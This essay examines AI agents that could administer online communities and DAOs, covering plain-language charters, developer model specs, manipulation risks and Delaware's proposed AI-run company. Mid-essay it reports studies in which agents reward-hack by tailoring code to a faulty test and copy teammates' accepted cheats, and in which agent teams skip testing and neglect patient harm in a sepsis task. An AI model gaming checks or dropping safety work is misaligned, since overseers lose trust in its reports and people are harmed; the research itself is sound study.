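In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider considers giving an agent the hardest job, interpreting the rules. He starts from a problem he calls "implicit feudalism", in which whoever runs an online forum or group chat usually rules it and members can't vote them out. Running a server takes expertise, so power goes to people who have that expertise or pay for it.

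Schneider distinguishes mechanisms that always give the same output for the same input, such as a vote count, from those that rely on judgment, such as a court. Every working government combines the two. He used to think that online groups needed fixed software at the base, which he and his collaborators called "modular politics". The software would hold the administrator's powers, and members would add modules to control them, such as a referendum to remove a moderator or a panel chosen by lot. Some modules could leave room for judgment, but he thought the base had to follow exact instructions, or the technicians would gradually regain power. Schneider has seen a mild form of this at Social.coop, a democratic social network, where the technical team sometimes implements members' decisions slowly or not at all.

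Modular politics has not spread as he hoped. His own prototype was hard to build. Decidim, a platform for involving citizens in city government, depends on governments that are willing to give up power, which are rare. DAOs built with Aragon, a modular toolkit, have often suffered from hacking and from people gaming the rules. When rules are clear, people are tempted to violate their spirit for private gain. Complicated rules return power to experts, because few people intuitively understand something like quadratic voting.

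Two developments made him reconsider. The AI company Anthropic chose to guide its model, Claude, with a long essay in plain English instead of a list of commands. People also began letting an agent called OpenClaw run their computers, which caused a lot of chaos but showed that agents could manage technical systems from instructions in everyday language.

Schneider therefore proposes constitutional agents, which administer a group by interpreting a charter written in ordinary language. Each community would write its own charter, perhaps from a template. The charter could include the community's values and exact procedures, such as the majority needed to amend it. The agent would work out how to apply the charter using the platform's existing features, so nobody would need to program a module. A supermajority of members could overrule the agent, and the platform could impose its own charter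 on every community.

He reached this conclusion reluctantly. Research by his colleagues at Metagov, a group that studies online governance, suggests that using AI may just replace the work of governing with the work of managing bots. He also worries about the biases models acquire in training.

The best argument for Schneider's proposal is that ordinary members could read and amend the rules. Arbitrum's constitution is already in plain English, but no smart contract can apply it. However, members who can read a charter still can't be sure how an AI agent will apply it. Schneider suggests that a well-written charter could compensate for a model's biases, but he offers no test of this. Event Horizon found that written instructions changed its voting agents' reasoning only slightly.

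The power to overrule the agent also needs protection. If the agent controls every administrative function, including the vote count, an override works only if the agent carries it out, so the vote would have to run on software that the agent can't change. That brings back some fixed code, though far less than modular politics requires.

### The charters that come with the model

AI developers write charters for their models, so a community's agent would follow its developer's charter as well as the community's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which runs to nearly 30,000 words, relies mainly on explained values and judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. Schneider quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the constitution "encourages Claude to think of itself as a particular type of person".

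OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

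Both companies combine judgment with some firm limits, much as Schneider recommends for communities. OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, while Anthropic puts more weight on the model's character. If a majority voted for something legal but unfair to a minority, an agent guided by OpenAI's text might be more likely to carry it out than one guided by Anthropic's. This is only a guess from the documents, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave.

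For a community, it matters more that its members can't amend either document. Even a unanimous vote in a DAO could not change the limits OpenAI sets. A new version of the model could also apply an unchanged charter differently, which would change the community's rules in practice without a vote. A DAO could keep its agent on one version of a model until members had tested the next one on past decisions, but only while the developer kept the old version available.

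### One rule, three administrators

Suppose a DAO wants to "fund projects that benefit the community" with grants of $10,000. It receives three applications. The first is for an app that 600 members use. The second is for a security review, which would have no users but might prevent a theft. The third is for a game whose author created 500 wallets to play it.

Fixed code needs a numerical rule, so the programmers might decide to pay any project used by at least 500 wallets. The contract would fund the app and the game but not the review. A human committee would probably fund the app and the review, and might catch the fake players if someone looked at the wallets. Its members might also favour their friends. An AI agent could weigh the same evidence as the committee and read a thousand applications in an afternoon, but an applicant could word an application to mislead it.

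| | Fixed code | Committee | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same facts always give the same result | Depends on who the members are | Close cases may vary between attempts or model versions |
| Manipulation | Inflate the number | Bribe, befriend or pressure members | Mislead the model, or keep resubmitting |
| Appeal | Only if a vote or a council can override the code | To the committee again, or to the voters | Quick to repeat, but the agent may repeat its mistake |
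| Correction | Vote for new code | Replace members | Rewrite the charter or change the model, then retest old cases |

Applicants can exploit an AI agent's unpredictability by resubmitting. Suppose an agent approves a certain weak application 20% of the time. An applicant who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting the money at least once. If the agent instead evaluates each submission 11 times and follows the majority, the chance of approval falls to about 1% per submission and 6% over five. This works only if the errors are independent, and it won't stop an application that the agent consistently misjudges.

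Appeals protect rejected applicants better than they protect the group's members. A rejected applicant has a reason to complain, but when an agent approves a bad project, the loss is spread over every member and perhaps nobody objects. A DAO could have the agent publish its reasons and hold each payment for a week while a small human panel hears appeals. The panel should also check some approvals at random. If a tenth of a large set of approvals are bad, checking ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one bad one. The panel would be spared most of the reading but would have the final say, so the DAO would still have to decide who sits on it.

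### Agents that copy one another's cheating

A large organization might use many agents that share a record of past decisions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads through such a record. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and about four-fifths of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

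| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Even without an example to follow, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they saw that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see it.

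Vaid's main explanation is that agents took a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. The evidence is that adding one line to say an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats marked as rejected.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if it was already recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

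Agents' behavior depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In a DAO, one agent might approve the game with 500 fake players, and other agents might then treat that approval as a precedent. This would repeat the "code is law" reasoning that whatever passes the check is allowed, even though the charter says otherwise. The comparison with Vaid's agents is loose, however, because they had an explicit rule against cheating and no honest way to pass the test. In governance, following precedent is often right, since applicants deserve consistent treatment, and it may be unclear whether an earlier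 decision was a mistake.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. A DAO could apply this by adding a decision to the agents' shared record only after the objection period ends.

### Agents that leave safety to someone else

Dividing a task among agents can also change the result. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found on 12 tasks that teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

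In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would bring the average cost to $1,445.

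Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. A DAO therefore couldn't rely on testing one agent or one task to predict how a team would behave.

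The gap may have arisen because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. This is a statistical association based on another model's reading of the agents' logs, and it was weaker for the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

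Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance. The result is still relevant to governance because changing only how the work was organized shifted the balance between two stated goals. A DAO might use one agent to check who is eligible for a grant, another to manage the budget and a third to make payments. Each could do its job correctly without any of them checking whether the grants benefit the community. Giving one agent authority over the others might solve this but would concentrate power that many DAOs were set up to spread. A DAO could give that role to a person whom members can remove.

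### Who would answer for harm?

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are registered, is considering a new kind of business with an AI agent as its legal manager. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls it an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The state would test the idea for 30 months in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies can be exempt from some rules. On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that legislators had not yet introduced the bill.

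An AIC would have one owner, called its member, who would choose the agent and keep the company adequately funded. The thousands of token holders in a DAO could not fill that role directly, so they would need to set up an ordinary Delaware company to be the member. Someone would then have to control that company on their behalf.

The AIC could sue and be sued, but its member would usually not have to pay its debts. Suppose an AIC has $200,000 and its agent causes a customer to lose $1 million. The customer could recover at most $200,000. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the member could lose this protection for fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or allowing activities that it should have known were outside the company's stated purpose. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* adds underfunding. By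 contrast, if a court treated a DAO as a general partnership, each partner might owe the full $1 million. North Korea's creditors argued that Arbitrum's DAO was such a partnership.

Supporters argue that victims would be better off with a company to sue than with an autonomous program that has no legal identity. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, wrote in Fortune (2026) that an AIC would provide "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The draft would also make fault easier to prove by presuming that an agent knows whatever it can work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen. A lawyer quoted by Spotlight Delaware compared the owner's protection to that provided by any limited liability company.

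That comparison leaves out the human manager, who in an ordinary company can be sued or imprisoned for breaking the law and so has a reason to be careful even if the owners are protected. An AI manager faces neither risk. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the protection too generous and poorly justified.

On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on states' AI initiatives. His question about the industry's role is reasonable. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the plan's authors were the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has a financial interest, since corporate taxes and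 fees supply about a third of its revenue.

As safeguards, the draft requires applicants to show that they can shut their agent down, and requires an AIC to tell customers about the owner's protection before dealing with them. But the secretary of state would run the trial, chair the committee that supervises it and appoint two of the committee's ten voting members. Companies could not appeal the committee's decisions, and the records they submitted would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Outsiders would find it easier to inspect a DAO's payments than to learn how an AIC had gone wrong.

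Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents share the work. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that liability rules assume a single agent, but many systems now divide a request among agents from different companies. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by presuming that an agent intended whatever it directed others to do. But in the sepsis experiments, much of the harm seemed to come from checks that no agent had told anyone to make.
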